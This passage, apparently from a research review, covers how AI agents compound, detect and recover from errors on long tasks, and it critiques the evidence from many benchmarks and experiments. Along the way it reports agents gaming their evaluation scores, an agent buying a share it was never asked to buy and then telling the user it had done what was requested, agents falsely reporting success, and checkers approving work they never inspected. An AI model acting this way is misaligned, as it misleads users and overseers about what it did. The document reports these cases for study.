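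The paper also cites early failures as a sign that errors lead to more errors. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. But tasks of every length had between three and six subtasks, so the first subtask of a very long task was probably much longer than that of a short one. Longer subtasks would tend to fail more often even if errors were independent.

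Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reduced the mixture problem by building tasks from similar steps, such as updating account balances or following a hidden chain of links. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them much less capable than today's best. A constant chance of success per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

The hidden-chain task offers some evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of two or four links, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with sixteen. If its average hazard over the first eight links had continued, it would have completed about 75% of the sixteen-link chains. However, the samples appear to be small, and another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better on sixteen links (33%) than on four (7%).

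Mittal also found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and described this as a rising hazard. But a hazard is calculated only from runs that have not yet gone wrong, while this average includes steps taken after an error. If an agent records a wrong balance at step 3, its balance at step 20 will usually be wrong too, even if all its later arithmetic is correct.

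A constant hazard can therefore produce a large fall in step accuracy. If an agent has a 2% chance of making its first error at each of 30 steps, and never repairs that error, so that every later step is also wrong, its average accuracy falls from 90% in the first ten steps to 60% in the last ten. Mittal's result is better evidence that errors persist than that new ones become more likely, and the study reports that agents rarely recovered after their first error. Separating old errors from new ones requires experiments that control what the agent sees.

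The paper's forecasts for real work warrant more caution. It predicts 42% success on eight-step tasks by applying the product rule to an average step accuracy of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

### Hazards across tasks and within a run

METR's data and Mittal's step accuracies measure different things. METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, but it doesn't show when a run went wrong. An agent that fails a ten-hour task may have made the fatal error in the first minute. The "hazard" in hour two is inferred from the difference between one-hour and two-hour tasks, whereas a hazard within a run concerns successive steps of the same task.

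These hazards can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent becomes more error-prone as it works, perhaps because its record grows longer and more confusing. On easy tasks, its chance of failing is 2% in the first hour, 4% in the second and 6% in the third. On hard tasks, it is 60%, 70% and 80%. If half the tasks are of each kind, the overall chance of failing among surviving runs falls from 31% to 23% and then 14%. It falls, even though the agent gets worse on both kinds of task, because most runs on hard tasks fail early and a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy ones.

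Telling the two apart requires running the same tasks repeatedly and recording when each fatal error occurred. Estimating the recovery rate also requires counting all errors, including the repaired ones, because an agent that makes few errors and one that repairs most of its errors can have the same hazard.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

The same difficulties affect more recent figures from real AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in. In October 2026 the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figures for March were 23% and 13%.

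If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a constant hazard predicts that the agents would finish 0.46², or 21%, of them in October and 5% in March. The agents did much better in both months. The October figures correspond to a Weibull k of about 0.44, which is lower than Hamilton's values for leading models.

But OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may hand over a six-hour task only when it looks routine, and keep the difficult ones or split them into smaller pieces. The longer delegated tasks would then be easier per hour than the shorter ones, and success would fall slowly with length even if the agents never repaired an error. Researchers may also choose tasks better as they learn what agents do well. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

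The type of work made a larger difference than these two length bands. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Watching a training run may take a person many hours but require few decisions. If such tasks are more common in the longer band, they would raise its success rate even if the agents recovered from no errors. A fairer test would give agents tasks drawn at random from each length band, including those that researchers would normally keep for themselves.

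## Experiments on what an uncorrected error does to later steps

An uncorrected error can distort later results, as when the bad data split in the mole study inflates every later score. It can also make the agent more likely to make new errors. Both effects make early repair more valuable, but only the second would show that the agent itself has become less reliable.

Difficult tasks produce many errors whether or not one error leads to another. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, experiments need to compare the same step with and without the earlier error.

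### Errors that cluster

The earlier figures on failed edits come from *SWE-agent* (2024), where the rate of eventual success fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after one failure. About half of the agent's 2,294 runs with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model now long out of date, contained at least one failed edit.

Differences in difficulty could produce exactly this drop. Suppose that 9.5% of edits are impossible for the agent, and that it has an 86% chance of success on each attempt at the rest and retries until it succeeds. It will eventually make 90.5% of all edits but only 57% of those that fail the first time, even though no failure makes the next attempt harder.

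Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, controlled for difficulty by comparing runs of the same language model on the same task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and software tasks three times. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of successful runs, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. The chance that a call would deviate rose by 22.7 percentage points when the previous call had deviated, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%.

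Lee interprets this as a causal effect, but the design doesn't establish one. Chance determines which of an agent's three runs goes astray, but nobody randomised the individual calls. Agents often use the same tool several times in a row, so unusual tools would cluster even if every call were sensible. An agent already in trouble may also try unusual tools for a while. The effect was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), which suggests that many deviations were harmless. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both deviation and failure, and proposes testing this by steering some runs back to the usual tools partway through.

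Someone reading a failed run afterwards can also see only that one error followed another, not whether the agent would have made the second one anyway. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) has a category for failures in which an early mistake, such as a wrong ID or a missing filter, stays in the agent's working materials and distorts later steps. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% involved errors that stemmed from earlier ones.

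### Planting errors in the record

Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment that can separate the two. They gave each language model a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, added its number to a running total and reported the result. If the total was 57 and the next word was worth −45, the correct answer was 12. The model got all the knowledge it needed from the dictionary and its plan from the sequence of words.

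Almost every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main comparison, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Unlike in Mittal's step accuracies, an old error therefore did not count again at every later turn. Accuracy still fell as the task went on. The growing length of the record or the growing number of errors in it could have caused the decline.

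Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. They always measured accuracy at turn 100 and kept the format of the record the same. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was. Because the researchers planted the errors, the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text. The most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

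Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no mistakes. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors planted in those turns rose.

Training models to reason before answering made more difference. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way were equally accurate at turn 100 however many errors the record contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma 3, which lacks this training, to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Asking models to check the old total at every turn did not reliably help either, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

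This experiment is strong evidence that errors in the record can cause new ones, but its task had no files or tools, and it varied the error rate of the whole record. A single error may persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records without reasoning. Undisturbed, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later, so the model was adding one correctly to a wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

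### Do newer models still show the effect?

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking the same question repeatedly and inserting wrong answers as if the model had given them. The inserted answers reduced accuracy on the next attempt by an average of 36% in coding and 37% in spatial reasoning. All three models got worse at spatial reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers. So the immunity that Sinha and colleagues found in Qwen3 does not extend to every reasoning model and task.

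However, a model in this experiment can fail by repeating an old answer. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models multiple-choice science questions after ten planted mistakes, and between 75% and 99% of their wrong answers matched the planted one. A random pick from the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. In the running-total task, the correct answer changes from turn to turn, so copying explains less of the failure.

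*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks where errors have lasting effects. In one test, agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers saved 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They then restored each state with different versions of the agent's history, let a new agent continue, and counted how many of the next two or three squares that needed work it got right.

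With the original record, the agents got 50% of these squares right. When the researchers edited the record to show the correct value being entered but left the wrong value in the grid, accuracy fell to 44%. A truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for an equally long note with no useful information. A clean record had helped in the running-total task, which had nothing outside the record to fix, but here it hid an error that was still in the grid.

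Their other test used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The researchers stopped agents just after they had changed some data. They then varied two things independently, whether the change had taken effect and whether the agent saw a success or failure message. The table shows how often the agents went on to complete the whole task.

| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
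|---|---|---|
| Change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| Change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A failed change lowered the agents' success rate by about 3 percentage points when the message reported the failure accurately and by about 20 when it wrongly reported success. Because the researchers set both conditions, the difference is good evidence that concealing the failure caused most of the harm. The accurate message also stated that no data had changed, which may have made the problem unusually easy to fix.

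### Building on one's own faulty code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured how much earlier errors affect later bug fixes in real software. It used 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from the histories of 54 Python projects. Seven language models tried to fix every bug under two conditions. In one, the agent started each bug with the human developers' fixes for all earlier bugs in place. In the other, it started with the code it had produced for the earlier bugs.

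The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the correct repository and 36.5% when they started from their own earlier work. The gap grew later in the chain. GPT-5.5 fixed about 62% of first bugs in both conditions, as expected, since there was no earlier work to inherit. It fixed 76% of third bugs when starting from correct code and 28% when starting from its own. Later bugs were no harder when the starting code was correct, so difficulty can't explain the decline in fixes when agents built on their own work.

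This comparison supports a causal claim about the inherited code but does not show that the agents worked less carefully after an error. In a chain from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers fixed an early bug by changing five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later made the correct change for another bug, but a test still failed because the earlier work was missing. Some tests also require behaviour that no bug report mentioned, so part of the gap may come from information that only the developers' fixes contained.

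Letting the agents keep their earlier conversation made almost no difference on average, because the damage was in the code and a record of how it happened did not repair it. These agents fixed 36.9% of bugs.

Jin and colleagues also count 318 of 663 later failures (48%) as "chain errors", because the same model fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these failures happened by chance. If an agent had a 60% chance of fixing a bug whichever code it started from, 60% of its failures on inherited code would still count as chain errors, because it would happen to succeed when it started from correct code. The difference between the average success rates on inherited and correct code is better evidence.

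### Separating compounding from history

Peng and colleagues propose a general way to make such comparisons. A long task may fail more often because it has more steps that can go wrong, because its steps are harder, or because earlier work has made later steps harder. They call the last of these history dependence. To look for it, they first measure the agent's success at each stage from a clean starting point, with the earlier stages already done. Multiplying these rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task, which already allows for the number and difficulty of the stages. They then compare it with success in natural runs from start to finish:

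horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4, and something beyond ordinary compounding has cut its success rate to about a quarter of the expected rate. A negative residual means that the agent did better than expected, perhaps by correcting its own errors.

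The residual may arise because the agent lost track of the goal, or because the clean starting points gave it hints that it lacked in the natural run. To tell these causes apart, Peng and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, for example clearing the conversation while leaving the files alone, and checking whether the residual disappears.

ChainSWE does not compare expected and observed success for whole chains, but its published figures allow a rough calculation. When each bug started from correct code, the agents fixed every bug in an average of 20% of chains. Because these were separate runs, 20% is an estimate of the expected success rate. When the agents worked through the chains on their own code, they fixed every bug in 17%. The residual, ln(0.20/0.17), is only about 0.16, even though success on individual bugs fell by 22 percentage points.

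The two results are compatible because a failed repair mostly harms runs that can no longer fully succeed. An agent that fixes all three bugs never has to build on a failed fix. The residual therefore leaves out most of the harm that a failed stage does to later ones, although it can reflect harm from a long record or from hidden flaws in work that passed its tests.

In the multiplicative model, any error is fatal, so further errors don't change the chance of finishing. They do matter when the agent can go back and repair its work. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a new error at each step when its work is clean, and a 10% chance while an earlier error remains. If it leaves an error in place for 20 steps, it will make an average of two more, instead of the 0.4 expected at the 2% rate. If it has an 80% chance of repairing each error, its chance of restoring clean work is 80% with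 the first error alone, but 51% with all three.

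## Experiments on whether agents notice their errors

How long an error stays in an agent's work depends first on whether the agent notices it. Estimates of how often agents notice their errors range from about 5% to about 90%. Most of this variation comes from how much evidence the error leaves and whether the agent checks that evidence.

### The dispute over self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after reviewing their own answers, though many researchers at the time hoped that review alone would improve accuracy. The models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on those problems, but its accuracy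 on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 76% to 38% after one review.

When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to end the reviews as soon as an answer was correct, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 76% to 84%. The key gave the model a perfect catch rate and no false alarms. They also showed that the gains reported in two earlier studies came from the same help.

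Later work mostly fits this explanation. Chen, Su and colleagues review it in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) and note that successful corrections typically used an outside signal, such as the result of running code. They also cite a 2024 finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could repair a reasoning error when told where it was but could not find it themselves. The optimists and the sceptics had largely measured different things, since a model given a failed test or a marked error does not have to detect the mistake itself.

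Chen and colleagues then tested whether it matters where an error appears. They inserted a wrong result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. On problems where Qwen2.5-72B had already let the error pass, it explicitly rejected the error 17% of the time. When the same claim also appeared as an entry in the system's memory, the model rejected it 70% of the time. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning helped much less, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain.

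However, the final answers hardly improved. The model often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so counting only explicit objections can underestimate how often a model avoids an error.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often reconsider while they work through a problem. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models on five sets of mathematics problems and examined what each wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of the reconsiderations confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reconsiderations made up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

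The 2% understates how often the reviews corrected wrong answers, because it is a share of all problems, including those the model got right at first. If a model gets 80% of problems right at first and 82% after review, the reviews have corrected a net one in ten of its wrong answers. That is still low, but these reviews raised accuracy, unlike those of 2023.

Reasoning models seem to catch more errors before their first answer than after it. According to *FoE* (2026), 67% of their responses to errors in a first solution were genuine corrections, while in later solutions most were refusals to correct or changes that only looked like corrections. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 22% to 35% of self-corrections began without any visible sign of error, and many of these were doubts about correct steps.

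Checks made after a model reaches an answer can achieve very little. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers this way, and all five changes were to formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The models in these studies are well behind today's best. Mathematics problems also give a model little to consult except its own reasoning, while agents can run programs and inspect files.

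### Agents checking finished work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the catch rate of ten agents that carry out computing tasks by typing commands. Language-model judges identified when the agent in each run first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the files from that point and ran the official grader to see whether the solution was right before the agent checked it.

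The agents checked their solutions in more than 99% of runs and caught 61% of the wrong ones, with individual agents ranging from 49% to 72%. They also flagged just under 10% of correct solutions as wrong. They repaired about half of the errors they caught, for an overall recovery rate of roughly 30%.

Only 52% of the solutions that passed an agent's own check were correct. Based on the averages, about seven in ten first solutions were wrong, so even a check that caught most errors let many through.

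*FeatureArc* (2026), which tests coding agents on adding features to a program in stages, found almost the same figure with models as recent as Grok 4.7. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, its work passed the hidden tests 53% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, the rate was 53% when the agent's last self-test passed and 48% when it failed, so an agent's own test results gave it little information about whether its work was correct.

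When one stage failed the hidden tests, the agents did not notice the error in 95% of the stages that followed. Luo's agents were checking work they had just finished, while these agents had moved on to a new feature and probably had little reason to reopen the old one. Agents may therefore be much less likely to catch an error once they start the next part of a task.

### Obvious and plausible faults

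In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared visible errors with silent ones by planting a single fault in the tools of six language models as they worked through 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Some faults produced an error message because the tool timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted one of its settings. With others, the tool appeared to work but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

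The agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error and 59% of trials with a wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 27% of comparison trials in which the tool call had succeeded. If they made unrelated complaints at the same rate in the other trials, they noticed the explicit error about 88% of the time and the wrong value only about 44% of the time.

Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a closely related one that lacked the extra reasoning. The reasoning models' detection rate was 9 percentage points lower, although they changed their next action more often, and the two groups recovered equally often. In a further test with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, detection of wrong values stayed at about 60% when the agents were told to check every result. A language model judged detection from what the agents wrote, so an agent that adjusted for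 a fault without mentioning it counted as missing it.

An agent can notice a wrong value only if something contradicts it. It can spot a fuel reading that exceeds the tank's capacity, but a reading of 30 litres instead of 40 may look normal. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent may see information that contradicts a planted fault in one run but not in another run with the same fault. A measured catch rate therefore depends partly on the test's design.

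Agents also ignore evidence they already have that contradicts their errors. Among the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 72% contained an earlier message or observation that contradicted the error. The agents did not use it in 88% of these cases. One checking agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Because all of these runs failed, the 88% overstates how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

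### A measured loop on spreadsheets

Dastidar measured what a separate check adds to a working product, the business-analysis agent of his company, Leni. The check has four steps:

1. **Execute:** a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, edits and saves a spreadsheet.
2. **Observe:** an ordinary spreadsheet program recalculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back.
3. **Compare:** a small model trained for this job compares the values with the request.
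4. **Correct:** if the small model flags a problem, the large model fixes it and the small one checks again.

The second step matters because the software the large model uses to write formulas does not calculate them. A formula can look right when the model writes it and still produce the wrong number.

The loop ran on 397 benchmark tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets it checked were wrong. The small model flagged eight spreadsheets, all of which were wrong, and the large model repaired six of them. These counts give the 20% catch rate and 75% repair rate quoted earlier. Because the counts are so small, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 10% to 35%, and the true repair rate from 40% to 93%.

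The complete system scored 91.25%, compared with 80.25% for the bare model on a public leaderboard. The loop accounted for 1.5 points of the 11-point difference, and better instructions and surrounding software accounted for the rest. The instructions and software already included a step in which the model validated its own work, so the loop had to find errors that this step had missed, which may be why it caught so few.

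The check never flagged a correct spreadsheet, but a pass multiplied the odds that a spreadsheet was right by only 1.25. A pass from Luo's terminal agents, which caught three times the share of errors but raised some false alarms, multiplied the odds by about 2.3.

In a further experiment, the large model took over the comparison from the small model and checked the spreadsheets it had just made. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar suggests that a model tends to rationalise its own work, and concludes that the checker should be independent. But each version ran only once, and neither used a second large model that had not made the spreadsheets. The drop could therefore be due to chance or the loss of the small model's special training, rather than the loss of independence. The vendor was also evaluating its own system, and nobody outside the company has repeated the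 experiment.

### What each source of truth can miss

Every check compares the work with a source of truth. The table shows how five checks apply to the mole study. A unit test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as expected, and a validation score is a classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training.

| Source of truth | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
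|---|---|---|
| Running the program | The code looks for photographs in a folder that doesn't exist | The code runs, but splits the data by photograph instead of by patient |
| Unit tests | The same photograph is in both the training and test sets | Different photographs of one patient are in both sets, and the test compares only file names |
| Validation score | Scrambled labels push accuracy down to chance | Leaked test data push accuracy up |
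| A second model | The reviewer reads the splitting code and asks about repeat patients | The reviewer reads only the report, which mentions a "random split" |
| The same model | It copied a number wrongly into a table | It still believes that a random split of photographs is safe |

Running a program gives an agent evidence that does not depend on its own judgment. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent found that code supplied by its human operator produced invalid numbers at one starting point, and it documented the fix. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that checks equations while a model is reasoning. If the two sides of an equation differ, the system interrupts the model, discards everything written after the faulty step and gives the model both values. This check would not catch a correct calculation of the wrong quantity.

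Unit tests can check whether work serves its purpose, but only in the ways their author thought to test. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official tests of several agent benchmarks. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the reference solutions to 36 of 106 tasks still got full marks after the auditors removed part of each one. An agent that relied on those tests could leave out the same part without noticing.

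A validation score reflects the whole chain of work, so it is useful when nobody knows where an error might be. But an agent that looks for faults only when the score is disappointing will miss any fault that raises it. The agents in *Infinity Machine* gamed their scores on four occasions. On two of those occasions, the agents described the exploit in their notes before the operator found it in the scores, so the operator would have caught it sooner by reading the notes.

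A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each catch 60% of errors and miss errors independently, only 16% get past both, but if both miss the same ones, 40% do. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, and the copies reached 83% accuracy with nine responses. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88%.

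The second model also has to look at the evidence. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their failed runs, but nobody has rerun them with such a reviewer. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate planning, working and checking roles, some checkers approved work without inspecting it. In one group of tasks, checkers accepted 39% of the work they should have rejected.

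Finding the exact mistake is harder still. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six leading models as judges, and none identified the first mistake in more than a third of software-engineering or computer-use runs. A much smaller model trained on labelled mistakes did better, so finding mistakes may depend more on training than on general ability.

A second model can also make the work worse if it is allowed to edit it. In *TeamBench*, on tasks where a single agent already scored 90% or more, the checkers' edits lowered the score by about 10 points. This is the break-even problem from the repair-pass formula.

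## Experiments that restart agents just after an error

In ordinary runs, agents make different mistakes at different times, so one agent may seem to recover well only because its mistakes were easy to repair. Several recent experiments avoid this problem by starting every agent from the same mistake. The researchers save an agent's record, files and data just after an error, then have each agent continue from an identical copy. The comparison then doesn't depend on how often each agent makes such errors itself. In the mole study, the researchers would save the project just after an agent had split the data by photograph, then count how many agents split it again by patient before reporting a result.

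Researchers can also vary how much they tell the agents about the error. A simple warning should help a lot if agents fail mainly because they don't notice it, but little if they can't work out how to repair the damage.

An agent might also fail because the task was too hard for it from the start. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by running every task with and without a planted fault, a lost confirmation message. Two small versions of the language model Llama completed 84% of runs without the fault and 39% with it. Agents succeeded with the fault in only 47% of the cases where they had succeeded without it, so task difficulty explains only a minority of the failures.

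### SecondChance

Dokme and colleagues built SecondChance from errors that agents had made on their own. To collect them, they had ten open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, make 4,568 attempts at tasks from three existing benchmarks:

- τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of a phone company or bank
- BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard), in which an agent carries out a series of scripted requests
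- AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps described earlier

A program compared each change the agents made against a reference solution and flagged those that differed. A language model then picked out doubtful cases for individual review. The final collection contains 129 errors: 38 from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. In one BFCL run, a user asked the agent to add a company to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it ordered a share in the company instead and told the user that the company was on the list.

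Twelve models continued from these errors, once at each of four levels of help, for 5,760 runs in total. Ten were open-weight models. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, worked only on the τ²-bench and BFCL errors. The table shows how often the models corrected the error and how often they recovered completely, meaning they also finished the task properly.

| Help | What the model learned | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: recovered completely | All models: corrected | All models: recovered completely |
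|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | An earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | Which action it was | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | What the action changed, how to undo it if possible, and when to involve the user | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model at every level. It recovered completely from 12 of 75 errors without help and from 20 with a plan.

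### Why a warning barely helped

In BFCL, the models corrected the error in 11 of 444 runs without help, 11 with a notice and 11 with the location, but 72 with a plan. The pattern in AppWorld was similar, with 8 corrections in 538 runs without help, 11 with a notice, 8 with the location and 25 with a plan.

Failing to notice the error therefore can't be the only obstacle. An agent that learns which action was a mistake still has to work out what was wrong with it, what the data should look like and which commands would restore it. The plan supplied much of this information at once, so the experiment does not show which part was hardest.

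Some models may have ignored the warning. On the τ²-bench errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though two thirds of these runs included a notice or the error's location. Telling the customer did not guarantee a repair. With a plan, the small model gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of runs but corrected it in none.

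Multiplying a catch rate from one experiment by a repair rate from another can give a misleading recovery rate, because the repair rate may depend on how the error was found. Luo's terminal agents repaired about half of the errors they caught themselves, while most of these models repaired almost none of the errors that others pointed out. An agent that finds an error by running a test already has some evidence of what is wrong, which a bare notice does not provide.

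Newer models may make better use of a warning. Dokme and colleagues restarted agents just after each of the 18 τ²-bench errors that had a known fix, three times at each level of help. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 50% without help, 61% with a notice, 70% with the location and 91% with a plan. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, the figures were 0%, 0%, 2% and 54%. The errors came from only 14 tasks, all about phone service, so the size of the improvement may differ on other work.

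A further experiment used 18 BFCL errors and the ten open-weight models. In one condition, the researchers added the exact repair commands to the plan. In another, they repaired the error themselves and let the model continue.

| What the model started with | Error corrected at the end | Task passed |
|---|---|---|
| The error, with no help | 2% | 2% |
| The error and a repair plan | 27% | 15% |
| The error, a plan and the exact repair commands | 41% | 18% |
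| The error already repaired | 91% | 46% |
| The whole task, from a clean start | – | 36% |

The models often finished the rest of the task once the error was gone, so the difficulty of the work was not the only reason they failed. But even when they were given the exact commands to repair the errors, they corrected only 41% of them.

### Correcting an error and passing the task

In SecondChance, an agent has corrected an error if the affected data are correct when the run ends. It passes the task if it satisfies the original benchmark's test. For a complete recovery, it must do both without damaging other data. In τ²-bench, it must also fulfil the customer's request, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error, either before or after repairing it.

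Agents often passed a task without correcting the error. Of the 84 AppWorld runs that passed, 40 left the original error in place, including a duplicate payment in some runs. Some of these errors may have been impossible for the agents to repair, since Dokme and colleagues had no known fix for 34 of the 54 AppWorld errors. But agents also passed without correcting errors that did have a known fix. In the reruns on τ²-bench, GPT-5.5 passed 36 of 54 tasks without help but corrected none of the errors, so counting each pass as a recovery would put its recovery rate at two thirds instead of zero.

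Agents also corrected errors but still failed the task. With a plan, the models made 151 corrections across the three environments, but only 72 of these runs were complete recoveries. BFCL had 72 corrections, 35 of which left the task unfinished. BFCL compares the data with the reference after each remaining request, so a correct repair made one request late may still fail.

Models sometimes undid their own corrections. Among BFCL runs with a plan, 84 corrected the error, and 13 of those later undid the correction. The same happened in 4 of 58 such runs in τ²-bench and 1 of 26 in AppWorld. In ten of the 13 BFCL cases, an open-weight model undid its correction after doing something the user had not requested. Models also undid the researchers' repairs at least once in 20 of 180 runs. An agent that checks its work only immediately after a repair would miss these reversals.

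### How much the scoring rule matters

The strict definition of complete recovery explains very little of unaided agents' low success rate. Across all models, they corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs, and 22 of those runs were complete recoveries. Counting every correction as a recovery would raise the rate to only 2%.

More importantly, some of the errors could not be repaired. Before testing any agent, Dokme and colleagues found a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 had none, and left the other 57 as unknown. No agent corrected any of the 15, and agents corrected only four of the unknown ones. On the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% with a plan and recovered completely from 54%, so its headline figure of 27% understates how well it handles repairable errors. Half of the twelve models still recovered completely from fewer than 10%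 of the same errors, so their low scores mostly reflect their own inability to recover.

GPT-6.1-sol's results depend heavily on the rule about telling the customer. Dokme and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the agent must explain the error and get the customer's agreement before repairing it. The table shows the results of applying both rules to GPT-6.1-sol's reruns on τ²-bench.

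| Help | Complete recoveries in 54 runs, standard rule | Complete recoveries in 54 runs, consent required first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9 |
| Notice | 27 | 7 |
| Location | 32 | 2 |
| Repair plan | 44 | 43 |

Under the standard rule, more help produces more recoveries. Under the stricter rule, the notice and the location seem to make recovery less likely. With those forms of help, GPT-6.1-sol usually fixed the error before telling the customer. With the repair plan, it was told to ask first and did. The low scores in the last column therefore mostly reflect the order of events rather than a failure to repair the error. Whether the order matters depends on the error. A customer may be glad that the agent has already switched off an unwanted service, but may want a say before it moves money between accounts.

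### Restarting an agent from its own failures

The agents in SecondChance resumed immediately after the error, usually from another model's record. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents resume their own failed runs, up to 25 steps after the mistake. Six agents worked on an office worker's simulated computer, which had up to 17 applications. In one run, the user asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open his order history at step 3, continued anyway, and falsely reported success at step 43.

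The researchers collected 619 failed runs and located the decisive mistake in each. They defined this as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the decisive one. This gave 2,250 starting points. The agent received the record of its run up to that point but no warning about the mistake, and could take up to 100 more steps.

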